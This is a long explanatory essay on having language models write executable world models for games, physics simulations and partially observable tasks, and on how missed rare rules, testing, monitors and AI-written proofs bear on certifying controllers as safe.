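He began with small games and complete English rules. Programs that passed tests on 40 random games were also right, or very nearly right, in the positions that a planner visited. For tic-tac-toe, he compared an accepted program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

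He then looked for a rule that matters in good play but hardly ever comes up in random play. None of the rules he tried in Connect Four qualified, because random players also reached, by chance, whatever a planner could force. So he took generalised chess, the 5×5 game from the DeepMind study, and added a tiebreak. If neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more material wins. Most random games end sooner, and the tiebreak decided only 2.5% of them. Games between competent players last longer, and he says the tiebreak decides about half of them. That looks too high, since by his own counts only 28% to 43% of those games reach move 100.

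A program without the tiebreak passed the acceptance test with a transition accuracy of 100%. It also agreed with the true game in over 98% of the positions its planner visited. Yet it won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent that planned with the true rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both sides had the true rules, the figure was 49.5%. The 9.1-point difference, measured over 4,800 games, has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7 points.

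Aguilar Martín wrote the losing program in these matches by hand, so that the tiebreak would be the only difference between the sides. He also had GPT-5.4 mini write 20 programs from a description that left the tiebreak out. Nine of them passed, and they scored 15.4 points below the baseline. For each of the nine, the tiebreak had decided none of the 40 random games that served as both examples and test. In ten of the other sets, it had decided at least one game, and none of those ten programs passed. Programs written from the complete rules scored 2.4 points below the baseline, so other faults probably account for some of the 15.4 points.

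The study has a single author, uses small games and relies on a rule chosen to cause trouble. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

### The chance of missing a rule

Let r be the probability that one random run triggers a rule. One run misses it with probability 1 − r, so N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. If an undetected omission costs c, the expected harm is

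c × (1 − r)^N.

For the chess tiebreak, r is 2.5% and c is 9.1 points of win rate.

| Random runs in the test | Chance that all miss the rule | Expected loss of win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 5.5 points |
| 40 | 36% | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7 points |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.06 points |

A hundred runs will usually trigger this rule, but rarer rules need far more. If one run in 10,000 triggers a rule, testers need about 46,000 runs to cut the chance of missing it to 1%. The DeepMind system learned from five recorded games. Even the 2.5% rule would be missing from all five 88% of the time, so the system depended on its English descriptions for anything rare. In a power station, c might be a wrecked turbine instead of a few lost games, but testers would be no less likely to miss a rule with the same r.

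The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which is easy to arrange in a game but hard in a plant. Suppose that no runs trigger a rule in half of all seasons, and 5% of runs trigger it in the other half. The average is still 2.5%, but 100 runs recorded in a single season would have about a 50% chance of all missing the rule, not 8%. Retesting the model on the same record after each repair does not increase N.

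The formula also treats the harm from a missing rule as fixed. To defend this assumption, Aguilar Martín moved the tiebreak from move 30 to move 100. The share of random games that reached the tiebreak fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of competently played games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%. So the rule became much rarer in testing without becoming less relevant to good play. The formula leaves out every other kind of fault, including rules that the builder saw in the record and failed to write down.

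Nobody knows r for a rule that nobody has thought of, but testers can use the same calculation in reverse. Suppose they draw 100 fresh runs after the builder has finished. If more than 3% of such runs would expose an error, the program has less than a 5% chance of passing all of them. For N runs, the limit is about 3/N. Calculating this limit requires no knowledge of the rules or the size of the game, but it applies only to runs like those in the test. A planner does not act at random, so its runs may differ from those.

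### Adding more examples

If the record lacks a rule, adding examples of it may not be enough for a builder to include it in the program. Aguilar Martín gave the builders 54 positions from real games in which the tiebreak decided the result, and up to 12 rounds of correction. The programs reached 95.9% accuracy but still left out the tiebreak. With 120 artificial positions, the larger builder broke rules it had already written correctly, and its program's accuracy fell to 0.4%. When the English description included the tiebreak, the builder wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

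In a larger trial, he varied the number of recorded games from 40 to 200. All 120 programs omitted the tiebreak, although sets of 200 games almost always contained it. He then found a fault in his own software, which cut each error message short and never gave the builder the right result. He fixed the messages and repeated the trial 12 times. All 12 programs still omitted the rule, and nine got nearly everything else right.

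The English description may have caused some of this, because it gave the rules of the original game, in which move 100 brings a draw. When Aguilar Martín tried Claude Sonnet, the model detected the positions that did not fit, but concluded that its draw "already matched the specification". Following a written rule despite contrary data is a different failure from being unable to infer rules. Rodionov's agents, which had no description, worked out many rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games.

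The acceptance test usually worked in these trials, because a program that contradicts its record cannot score 100%. But some trials drew a fresh set of games after each repair and stopped at the first perfect score. With 120 games per set, six of the smaller builder's 20 programs passed despite lacking the tiebreak, because it never mattered in the set they passed on. Testers can avoid this by keeping every old case in the test.

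A follow-up, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), shows that builders can sometimes infer a missing rule. It used simple simulations of motion, including a cart on a track with a wall and a pendulum with a stop, and left the wall or stop out of the description. When the record included a collision, two GPT-5.4 builders wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the obstacle was a sticky patch on a flat surface, they failed in all 156 attempts, most often by giving the patch a straight boundary instead of a closed one.

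A lack of data does not fully explain the failure with patches. Given the patch's shape and centre, the larger builder worked out the radius in all 20 cases. Given only the shape, it never found the patch, though a standard least-squares fit recovered the circle from 12 of the same 20 records. A builder that could call a fitting program might therefore do much better, but Aguilar Martín did not test one.

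### When the plan leads to the error

A missing rule does more damage if the planner has a reason to go where that rule applies. In the cart simulation, a small reward lies to the left and a larger one to the right, behind the wall. In 20 records the cart never hit the wall, and all 20 programs built from them passed the test without including a wall. Planners that used these programs drove the cart to the right, hit the wall and kept pushing against it. They earned almost nothing, while a planner with the true rules went left and collected the smaller reward.

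Readable rules do not by themselves protect a planner from errors in its model, and opaque models have the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often two common planning methods settle on plans that look good only because the model is wrong. The published neural models it tested could not detect such plans, and restricting the planner's actions removed only some of them.

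The same difficulty affects safety proofs when developers optimise a controller inside a formal model. If the model omits a real wall, the optimisation may favour a route through it, and the trusted checker will accept a certificate that the journey is safe. The model's average accuracy is a poor measure of this danger, because the optimisation can concentrate on the few states where the model is wrong.

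### The Beacon game

The function that infers hidden information can also be wrong and still pass its tests, as happened in the DeepMind study's bargaining game. Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon to show how bad the consequences can be.

Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns, and each must make eight safe moves. Safe moves alternate between 0 and 1, starting with 0 for type 0 and 1 for type 1, so a single safe move reveals a player's type to anyone who knows the rules. An unsafe move loses the game at once. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type. The game has a winner if exactly one guess is right, and otherwise it is a draw.

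Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that gives the correct type until the final guess, where it gives the wrong one. He tested it on 2,000 random games, and it passed all 8,156 checks. There were only about four checks per game because random players soon make a move that ends the game. Two random players reach the final guess in only one game in 65,536 on average, because they must get 16 moves in a row right with a chance of one half each time. Competent players always reach it. Two players using the correct function always draw, but a player using the flawed function lost all 1,200 games against one using the correct function.

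Beacon was designed to be an extreme case, and no language model wrote the faulty function. It proves that total failure is possible despite a long run of perfect scores, but natural games may seldom have such a sharp divide between random and competent play. Poker, for example, does not, because its deep betting sequences come from aggressive play, which random players produce more often than good ones do.

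A test can also leave out the inference function. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 write a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, from a description that did not mention which square was hidden. The program scored 100% on transitions because the moves work as usual, but it gave players the correct view of the board in only 2% of checks. More transition tests would not have found this error, so hidden information needs its own tests.

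### Testing where the planner goes

Testers can include the states that a competent planner seeks. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between planners that knew the true rules. The faulty function failed four of the 8,190 checks, so he could reject it. In the chess game, including a few competently played games lowered the score of the program without the tiebreak from 100% to 99.96%. The program would therefore fail if the pass mark were 100%, but not if it were 99.9%.

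Test states should not come only from planning with the program being tested, since its errors could steer the planner away from the states that would expose them. Aguilar Martín could use a planner with the true rules because he had written the games. Nobody has a complete set of true rules for a chemical plant, and the most informative states may be emergencies that operators try to avoid. Testing a program with one planner also gives little assurance about how it will perform with another.

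A fresh set of random runs is easier to obtain, and it catches some mistakes. In the follow-up, Aguilar Martín tested 1,034 generated programs again on runs that their builders had never seen. Of the 650 that had passed on their own records, 40 failed. Almost all the failures occurred in situations where a rule that the program had left out applied. But fresh runs of the same kind only increase N, and a rule that applies rarely enough can still go untested.

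Not every error that the tests miss matters. In one simulation, an object that touched a sticky band stopped just outside it. Nineteen of the larger builder's 20 programs passed every test, although they described only what happens when an object enters the band and not what happens inside it. An object that starts outside the band can never get in, so the omission doesn't harm a planner that uses these programs. They would become dangerous only if someone reused them for a system where an object could start inside.

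### Searching for counterexamples

Testers can search for a state in which the program is wrong instead of sampling states. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín ran a search that always explored the deepest unexplored position. It found the faulty belief after 17 positions, with no competent player to guide it. The search was easy in Beacon because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves only one path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error does not prove that there is none.

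Software engineers have combined this kind of search with program writing for about two decades, in a method called counterexample-guided synthesis. One component proposes a program, and a verifier either proves that it meets a specification or returns a case where it fails. The loop that builds code world models has the same structure, but it tests the program on a set of samples instead of using a verifier. Using a real verifier would require an exact reference to compare the program with. A chess referee can serve as one, but the designers of a grid model have only measurements unless they experiment on the grid.

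A language model could act as the adversary, but early evidence was discouraging. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) reports that leading models of the time solved nearly half of a set of programming problems but were much worse at finding inputs that broke subtly incorrect solutions. Letting them run code did not close the gap, and showing them a correct solution did not help much. Models have improved a great deal since, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

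### Several models and a monitor

When the data fit more than one model, a team can keep them all and accept a certificate only if it holds in each. Aguilar Martín's sticky patch shows how loosely data can constrain a model. Even if the team knew the patch was a circle, only six of 20 records would determine its centre and radius to within 0.1 units. If the patch could have any shape, none would, because the smallest convex outline around the recorded contacts always fitted the data as well as the true circle did.

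When the models disagree, the team can use the disagreement to choose what to measure next, as Schwoebel and colleagues' agent did. Agreement is less reassuring. If a team had kept all 20 of the cart programs whose records contained no collision, every one would have predicted a clear track. To include a wall, the team would need somebody's knowledge of the system, or a deliberately cautious model that allows for obstacles wherever nobody has looked.

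A monitor can catch an error that everyone missed, as it did on the tank's inlet, but usually only after the system has encountered it. Aguilar Martín gave the cart's planner a rule to mark any place where the real result contradicts a prediction and stop planning through it. After one collision, the planner stopped driving the cart into the wall, and the pendulum results were similar. The rule changed nothing when the model was correct. It was less reliable with sticky patches, and in the worst setting the object stayed stuck in seven of 20 runs.

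One collision is tolerable for a cart, but in some systems even the first mistake is unacceptable. Developers should design the backup controller for such a system independently of the accepted model, because a backup based on that model would also fail to account for whatever the model leaves out. The drawback is that an independent backup will be cautious even when the model is right.

### What a reader of the code can find

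One clear advantage of reading a program over testing it is that the text covers states no test run has reached. The pendulum simulation has one stop, at an angle of 1.4. Claude Sonnet wrote a program with that stop and another at −1.4, where no recorded run had been. The program passed both its acceptance test and a separate check for missing rules. Aguilar Martín found the invented stop by reading the code.

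GPT-5.4 builders invented similar stops in four other programs, and three of those programs also passed on fresh runs. He found all four by comparing the programs with the true rules on a fine grid of states and actions. This comparison is practical for a pendulum, which has two state variables and one action. With ten values for each of 20 variables, it would need 10^20 points. Reading the program therefore becomes more attractive as the number of variables grows, provided the program stays short enough to read.

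An omitted rule is harder to spot than an invented one, because the invented rule is written in the program. Some omissions still affect a line that a reader can check. The chess program without the tiebreak has to end the game at move 100, so a reader can find the line that declares a draw and ask whether it is right. The cart program without a wall has no such line, and its formula for motion is correct, so a reader will notice the omission only if they know about the wall or think to ask how long the track is.

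There is therefore little evidence that readers find such omissions. Aguilar Martín read the programs already knowing the true rules, because he had written them. Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial in which independent reviewers who don't know the true rules look for missing ones in programs that have passed their tests. Much of the material for such a trial already exists, since Aguilar Martín has kept all 1,034 programs from the follow-up and has tested them for the rules that their descriptions left out.

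## Can the method handle noisy, hidden and physical systems?

The carts, pendulums and board games in Aguilar Martín's tests gave exact readings. A real water tank has a float that sometimes sticks, an uncontrolled inflow and a valve with hidden wear. A formal model of that tank has to describe chance, hidden quantities and gaps in knowledge, and the builder has to learn about the tank from imperfect records.

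### Writing down chance and ignorance

Chance is the easiest of these to express. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values, with the probabilities written into the code. Suppose that a warning lamp should light when the tank is at 8 or above, and that it shows the right signal 85% of the time:

```
def lamp_is_lit(level):
    correct = flip(0.85)            # True 85% of the time
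    high = level >= 8
    return high if correct else not high
```

The program simulates the lamp's signal from the level, but an operator has to infer the level from the lamp. If high and low levels were equally likely beforehand, seeing the lamp lit once makes a high level 85% likely. Seeing it lit twice in a row raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, provided that the lamp's errors are independent. A stuck lamp would give the same wrong signal twice. An engineer can see that the code makes a new random draw for each signal and so doesn't model this fault.

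Ignorance is harder to handle, because there may be no good reason to choose any particular number. In the earlier example, the chance of a storm was somewhere between one in 2,000 and one in 500 per step. Counting pairs of storm steps, as before, gives an upper limit on the risk of an overflow in 100 steps. The limit is 0.12% if the chance of a storm is one in 2,000 and 2% if it is one in 500, so the certificate has to state 2%. Assuming a chance of one in 1,000 would give a more impressive limit of 0.5%, but nobody could defend that assumption.

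Language models can write probabilistic programs fairly well, but the main systems so far choose a single distribution rather than keep a range of them.

### Learning what an agent cannot see

Researchers in robotics call a decision problem with hidden quantities a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has four parts: the possible starting states, how each action changes the state, what the agent observes afterwards, and what reward it receives. In *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write each part as a short probabilistic program. Their system, POMDP Coder, starts with ten human demonstrations, which need not be skilful, and adds data from each of its own attempts at the task.

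POMDP Coder measures coverage, the share of recorded outcomes that have a probability above zero under the model, because several next states may be possible and no single one is correct. When a recorded outcome is impossible under the current program, the system shows the builder that case, along with samples of what the program produces, and asks for a revision. It chooses which program to revise by a form of Thompson sampling, much as REx does, and stops after at most 25 revisions.

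Coverage measures whether a program allows the recorded outcomes, not whether it gives them the right probabilities. A program in which the lamp is right 60% of the time covers the same records as one in which it is right 99% of the time, and a program that allows every outcome scores 100%. Curtis and colleagues found that the language model sometimes proposed distributions that were too broad. They had also tried measures that compare the probabilities themselves, but those led to more overfitting and gave the language model feedback that was harder to use. For a safety proof, allowing too many outcomes errs on the side of caution. But a proof that an overflow has less than a 1% chance does not limit the real risk if the probabilities in the model are guesses.

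The researchers tested POMDP Coder on two textbook problems and five small grid worlds that they had altered from the published versions. They compared it with alternatives that included a language model that chose each action directly, a program that copied the demonstrated actions, and tables of how often each outcome had followed each action. With five learned models per problem and ten episodes per model, POMDP Coder matched or beat all of these. Both the demonstrations and the system's own experience mattered. When it learned only from demonstrations, it walked into lava because none of them had shown that lava kills. It rarely discovered what a key was for without the demonstrations.

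The programs for how actions change the world reached full coverage on all seven problems, including on demonstrations held back for testing. The programs for the starting layout did much worse. In the grid world with a locked door, they covered 88% of the layouts in the training data but only 24% of the others. As with the power grid discussed earlier, whose laws are short but whose list of wires and relays is long, the rules of movement were easier to find than the ways a room can be arranged.

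### A robot looking for an apple

POMDP Coder has also run on a physical robot, a four-legged Spot with a camera on its arm, which had to find an apple. In a small room, the apple was always on one of three drawer cabinets. In a lobby with more than twenty pieces of furniture, it was on one of five round tables. From ten demonstrations in each place, POMDP Coder inferred which type of furniture the apple would be on, so the robot could skip the rest.

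Curtis and colleagues report that this made the search more efficient. The simplest baseline, which treated every unseen place as equally likely, still found the apple in eight of ten runs in the lobby and in all ten in the small room, where a better model could therefore only make the search faster.

This physical test required the builder to learn very little physics. People scanned the rooms beforehand, a neural network recognised the objects, and the robot moved in fixed steps. Only the apple's position varied. The method also needs someone to reveal the hidden states after each run. That is trivial when the robot ends up holding the apple, but an engineer would have to take a valve apart to reveal its wear.

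*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) presents Pinductor, which removes this last requirement by learning from observations, actions and rewards alone, much like closed-deck learning in card games. People still have to supply the vocabulary, a list of the quantities that make up a state. POMDP Coder needs the same help, which Curtis and colleagues list as a limitation. Neither system fully passes the first test, which is whether the builder can move to a new domain without new human design.

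### Many small rules instead of one program

A builder that writes one long program for a complicated system has to get everything right at once. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have the language model write hundreds of small programs instead. Each describes a single effect, such as a player dying on contact with a skull. The system multiplies their predictions together:

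P(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

Here pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to an outcome, θᵢ is that program's weight, and ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the tank is at 7 and the next level must be 7, 8 or 9. One program predicts a rise of 1 unit, and another, which applies when it rains, predicts a rise of 2. Each gives 80% probability to the level it predicts and 10% to each of the others. With equal weights, 8 and 9 each get 47%. If the second program has half the weight of the first, 8 gets 68%, 9 gets 24% and 7 gets 8%. A program that does not apply gives every outcome the same probability, so including it in the product does not change the final probabilities.

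The builder, GPT-4o, looks at short stretches of play, suggests causes in English and turns each into a Python function. The functions contain no probabilities, because language models were trained on far more ordinary Python than probabilistic code, so the surrounding software adds the probabilities afterwards. A numerical optimiser then fits a weight for each function to the recorded play and deletes any function whose weight falls below 0.01. This removes bad rules without breaking the rest. WorldCoder writes a single program and cannot discard bad rules this way, and in one game its program included a nonexistent ability to fire bullets.

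Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on a rearranged version of each. The builder saw less than a minute of play from each original game. The table compares the results with those of WorldCoder, a language model that chooses actions directly, and PPO, a standard method that trains a neural network by trial and error without a world model. A Pong score is the final margin in a game to 21 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the player reached the first key.

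| Method | Pong | Pong with three balls | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model alone | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned faster than anything else, using at most 3,000 steps of its own, but it lost badly at Pong. The neural network won comfortably once it had enough practice, as Sutton would expect. Only PoE-World scored in Montezuma's Revenge, which gives no reward until the player has made at least 100 correct moves. Its planner reached the key in five of nine attempts at the original game and four of nine at the rearranged one, so PoE-World's perfect score of 100 does not reflect every attempt. The table probably counts the best of three attempts with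 each learned model.

PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly for only 31% of random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. The planner could make a new plan when its current one stopped working, though in this game the researchers let it do so only 40% of the time. The system also learned a few hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes. For example, a player on a conveyor belt must have both feet on top of it. Without these constraints, the planner succeeded in only two of nine attempts at each version, although prediction accuracy hardly changed. Nine attempts are too few to be sure of the size of this effect.

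The constraints matter more for proofs than for play, because the software gives every outcome some probability and only a constraint can rule one out. A proof that the tank never overflows would have to rely on constraints learned from the same short record, and those constraints could miss rules, a risk that Aguilar Martín measured.

An Atari game is a program, so most of the uncertainty here comes from what the model leaves out, not from noise in the world. PoE-World gets the positions of objects from a separate tool that reads the game's memory, not from the screen. The researchers had to repair that tool by hand for each game, which they say rules out running the method on the full set of Atari games. PoE-World's finished model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, while WorldCoder's has fewer than 100. A reader can easily follow any one function, but to know what the model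 predicts, they also need the weight of every other function that applies at that moment.

### Searching for scientific models

Records of epidemics and cells contain noise that no programmer designed. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a scientific program to improve its score. A tree search chooses which version to rewrite next, favoring versions that rank highly and versions it has rarely tried.

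One task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories, up to three weeks ahead. Forecasters had to give a range of possible values, and the score penalised both inaccuracy and misplaced confidence. ERA's average error over the 2024–25 season was 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many expert teams. The comparison somewhat favours ERA because it was retrospective and used the data as of May 2025, including any corrections the teams could not have seen at the time.

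ERA also provides some evidence on the first test. In a separate trial on influenza, Aygün and colleagues kept the search the same and changed the language model. The error fell from 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are the best of three runs and come from validation data, not a final test, but the drop is well outside the usual variation between runs. More search helped less, with scores levelling off after 300 to 1,000 programs, so further progress would have to come from better builders or new ideas.

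All the winning programs are executable, but some are not readable enough to support a proof. Some of the best COVID-19 forecasters combined an epidemic model with a statistical trend, and an epidemiologist could inspect these programs. Others used gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The code that trains the trees may fit on a page, but the rules that produce the forecasts are in the fitted trees. When ERA could use any library on a general forecasting benchmark, it mostly chose gradient boosting and combinations of methods.

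The researchers then restricted it to basic libraries and asked for one program to cover all 97 datasets. The resulting program subtracts a base level, a trend, a seasonal pattern, the effect of holidays and the recent errors, in that order. A person can follow it, and its error was 27% lower than the error from repeating the last season. It was competitive with the leading entries at the time, while the unrestricted version, which had a separate program for each dataset, beat them all. Part of the readable program's success came from a library of holiday dates that people suggested.

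The COVID-19 forecasters that ERA wrote for the full season used only past admissions and population figures. They did not take actions as inputs, so they could not predict what a lockdown would do, and none of them is the kind of world model needed for safety proofs. Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising predictions from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes.

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits the data and is simple enough for people to read. Language models now propose many of the candidates. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) compared methods on a benchmark of 239 problems designed to prevent language models from recalling textbook formulas. The methods found the correct equation in fewer than 10% of cases.

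An equation with the wrong form can still fit its data closely. For example, water flows out of a hole in a tank at a speed proportional to the square root of the depth. Between depths of 8 and 9, a straight line matches that curve to within about 0.05%, but at a depth of 2, the same line predicts a flow 27% too fast. A builder with records only from a nearly full tank could choose the line because it is simpler, and a proof based on it would then assume that the tank drains faster than it does when it is nearly empty.

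### A neural network inside a proof

Even a correct equation may be too hard to solve exactly. Dalrymple's idea of checking a neural network's proposed solution is easiest to follow for a tank that drains at a rate equal to its level:

x′ = −x, with x = 1 at the start.

The exact solution is e^(−t). Suppose that a network has learned a function y(t) that also starts at 1. Put y into the equation and see what is left over. This remainder, r = y′ + y, is the residual, and it would be zero for a perfect solution. Suppose that its size never exceeds d. The error z = y − x starts at zero and obeys z′ = −z + r, so

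z(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) r(s) ds, and therefore |z(t)| ≤ d(1 − e^(−t)).

The error never exceeds d, however long the tank drains. The checker needs only the equation, the starting value and the limit on the residual, not the exact solution or any information about how the network was trained.

For example, if the network's output is the curve 1 − t + t²/2, its residual is t²/2, which is at most 0.02 up to time 0.2. The formula then limits the error at time 0.2 to 0.0036, and the true error is 0.0013.

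For a real network, the hard part is bounding the residual at every moment. Measuring it at a thousand sample times doesn't bound it between those times. To cover the gaps, a checker can split the time into short intervals and calculate guaranteed bounds on the network's output and slope in each. The proof also assumes that x′ = −x. If the real tank drains by a different law, the prediction will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

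### Why the bounds become loose

The draining tank is an easy case because its past errors die out. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow at a rate of 1 per day, the limit on the error after t days becomes d(e^t − 1), where d is the limit on the residual. Suppose d is 0.001 and the quantity of interest always stays between −1 and 1. After five days the limit on the error is 0.15, which may be useful. After 7.6 days it exceeds 2, the full width of the range, and rules nothing out. Reducing the residual tenfold, perhaps with a much larger network, delays this by only 2.3 days.

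The choice of proof method can also make an error bound looser than necessary. A common general-purpose bound uses only how strongly the rate of change depends on the state and ignores whether that dependence makes errors grow or shrink. For the draining tank, it gives d(e^t − 1) again. At time 5, this bound is 147 times the residual, although the true error is still smaller than the residual.

More variables make this worse. Suppose a checker records the possible values of two quantities as a square, with one range for each. If the system turns the square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is about 1.4 times as wide. After 20 turns, the recorded ranges are 1,024 times as wide, although the true set of possibilities has not grown. Checkers can avoid much of this by using tilted shapes, but these take more computation as the number of quantities rises. For a fluid,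 the state is the velocity at every point in space, and the proof has to bound the residual at every point.

### Where opaque models are ahead

Weather is chaotic and high-dimensional, and no short set of readable rules predicts it nearly as well as learned models do. Since about 2023, neural networks trained on decades of past weather have matched or beaten the physics-based forecasts of leading weather centres on many standard measures, using far less computation per forecast.

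Explicit models still contribute to this success, because the networks learn largely from reconstructions of past weather that physics-based programs helped produce. Those programs are long, because forecasters have added many hand-tuned formulas for clouds, soil and small-scale turbulence to the equations of motion. Dalrymple could correctly reply that a proof needs only a bound on the weather, but a grid operator who must prepare for every storm the bound allows will run the grid less efficiently than one with a good forecast.

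Video is a harder case for readable models. Networks can generate convincing scenes of splashing water, cloth and crowds, and nobody knows how to write compact rules for any of these at that level of detail. But realistic video can still get basic physics wrong. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point to Diamond, a 2024 neural world model that sometimes let the player walk through a wall or teleport, even after learning from almost 100 hours of play. Newer networks make fewer such mistakes, but they contain no line of text that a reviewer could read to confirm that walls are solid.

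A readable model of a scene also depends on recognising what is in it. The apple-hunting robot used a neural network for this. If such a network fails to detect a person, the formal model omits them, and a proof about the model does not ensure their safety.

### Learned models with a measured error

One compromise is to have a network learn a model small enough to verify, and to measure how far that model departs from reality. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this approach. A network groups the agent's observations into the states of a simplified model. A verification program checks the specification in that model, and the certificate also includes the abstraction error, the gap between the simplified model and the real environment. The method needs a way to sample the environment but doesn't need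 its equations.

The two parts of such a certificate, the risk in the simplified model and the abstraction error, add up. Suppose the simplified model has a collision risk of at most 1% over 100 steps, and its probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points in total at each step. The real risk could then be as high as 1% + 100 × 0.1%, or 11%. The abstraction error accounts for 10 of those 11 percentage points, so better proofs about the simplified model could lower the figure by at most 1 point.

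Delgrange says that current estimates of the error are conservative, and that many assume a fixed stream of data or a fully explored environment. In his example, a delivery robot trained in the main corridor of a warehouse judges a rarely used shortcut to be quick and safe, but its data contain none of the forklift traffic there. He wants the verifier to mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has gathered more evidence. He also describes methods that apply the earlier idea of a range of probabilities. They keep a set of plausible models and accept a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement in all of them. So far these methods work mainly on small problems with a lot of recorded data.

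This approach may work for systems that nobody can describe in readable code, but people lose the ability to read and edit the model directly. A machine can check the simplified model, but its states are groupings that a network learned, so an engineer could not find the line that limits the inflow to 2 units and change it to 3. Reviewers would have to trust the measured error instead, which covers only situations like those in the data.

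### Which physical systems have such models

Li and colleagues sort world models by the form they take and the kind of world they describe. Their map lists four systems that write executable code for physical worlds, which include simulated households and the physics of games, but none for social worlds, where the model would have to predict what people say or want.

There are few results from outside simulation. Language models have written readable programs that predict where a robot is likely to find an apple, and partly readable ones for hospital admissions. None of the systems above has modelled a power grid, a river, a chemical plant or a car in traffic, and ARIA's pilots have not reported such a model. A building's heating system would be a sensible next trial. It has drifting sensors and hidden heat flows, but engineers can experiment on it cheaply and switch it off if the model is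 wrong.

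## If machines also write the proofs, what is left for people to check?

After a builder writes a good model of a heating system, someone must still prove that the controller is safe in that model. AI systems are now very good at finding proofs, so what remains for people to check is the specification and the model's assumptions. The fourth test is whether human review stays manageable as the output grows, which depends on how long the specification and assumptions get and how often reviewers miss a mistake in them.

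### Why proofs suit large-scale search

Finding the tank's certificate took a few seconds, and checking it meant going through 30 cases. For harder problems, the gap between the work of finding and the work of checking is much wider, so developers can use a lot of computation on the search without having to trust it. Suppose an AI prover produces a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. After 300 independent attempts, it has about a 95% chance of having produced at least one. The trusted checker will have rejected all the invalid proofs, so the failed attempts only waste some computing time.

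Searching for a world model is riskier. Suppose a builder writes a correct model in 1% of its attempts, and in another 1% a wrong model that passes the acceptance test, like the chess programs that passed without the tiebreak. On average, half of the accepted models will be wrong, however many attempts the builder makes.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, combines proof search with learning. A language model first translated mathematics problems from English into millions of formal statements in Lean, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. A neural network suggests the next step, such as splitting the tank's proof into two cases, levels up to 7 and levels from 8 upwards. A tree search explores promising sequences of steps, and Lean rejects any invalid step. Completed proofs become training data, so the network improves and can attempt harder statements.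 For an especially hard problem, the system also generates many variants and trains on them.

Nobody has to label the proofs as right or wrong, so this loop is close to what Sutton recommends. It also works with bad translations, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid statement to prove or disprove. But for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a proof of a mistranslated version would have been useless. People translated those problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of the six.

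### General models have caught up with specialised provers

At the start of 2026, specialised systems were far ahead of general models on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the rankings from that January, when Aleph Prover, from the company Logical Intelligence, had solved 668 problems and GPT-5 had solved 28. The comparison was uneven because GPT-5 had one attempt with ten uses of its tools, while Aleph could spend up to $1,400 on a problem. Aleph solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 and 637 with a limit of $400. General models also did much better with more help. In about December 2025, G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reported 213 proofs from its best method for prompting AI agents.

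As of August 2026, Logical Intelligence claims that its *Aleph prover* has solved all 672 problems in the set, at an average of about $74 and six hours each.

The general models caught up within the year. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) tests systems on 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. Experts wrote each statement in Lean, and other reviewers checked it. The table shows some of the results from 29 October 2026.

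| System | Kind | Problems proved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100 | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100 | $0.96 |
| AlephProver | Specialised | 100 | $9.35 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 99 | $0.78 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 99 | $1.71 |
| Aristotle | Specialised | 86 | Not recorded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 83 | $1.44 |
| DeepSeek V4 | General | 16 | $0.14 |

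The conditions, if anything, favoured the specialised systems, which could prove separate lemmas first, while general models had to fit everything into one proof. Aristotle, made by Harmonic, also searched the web on 60 of the problems because Vals AI could not turn that off. Some low scores were not due to weak mathematics. DeepSeek V4, for example, proved nearly everything it submitted, but it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything.

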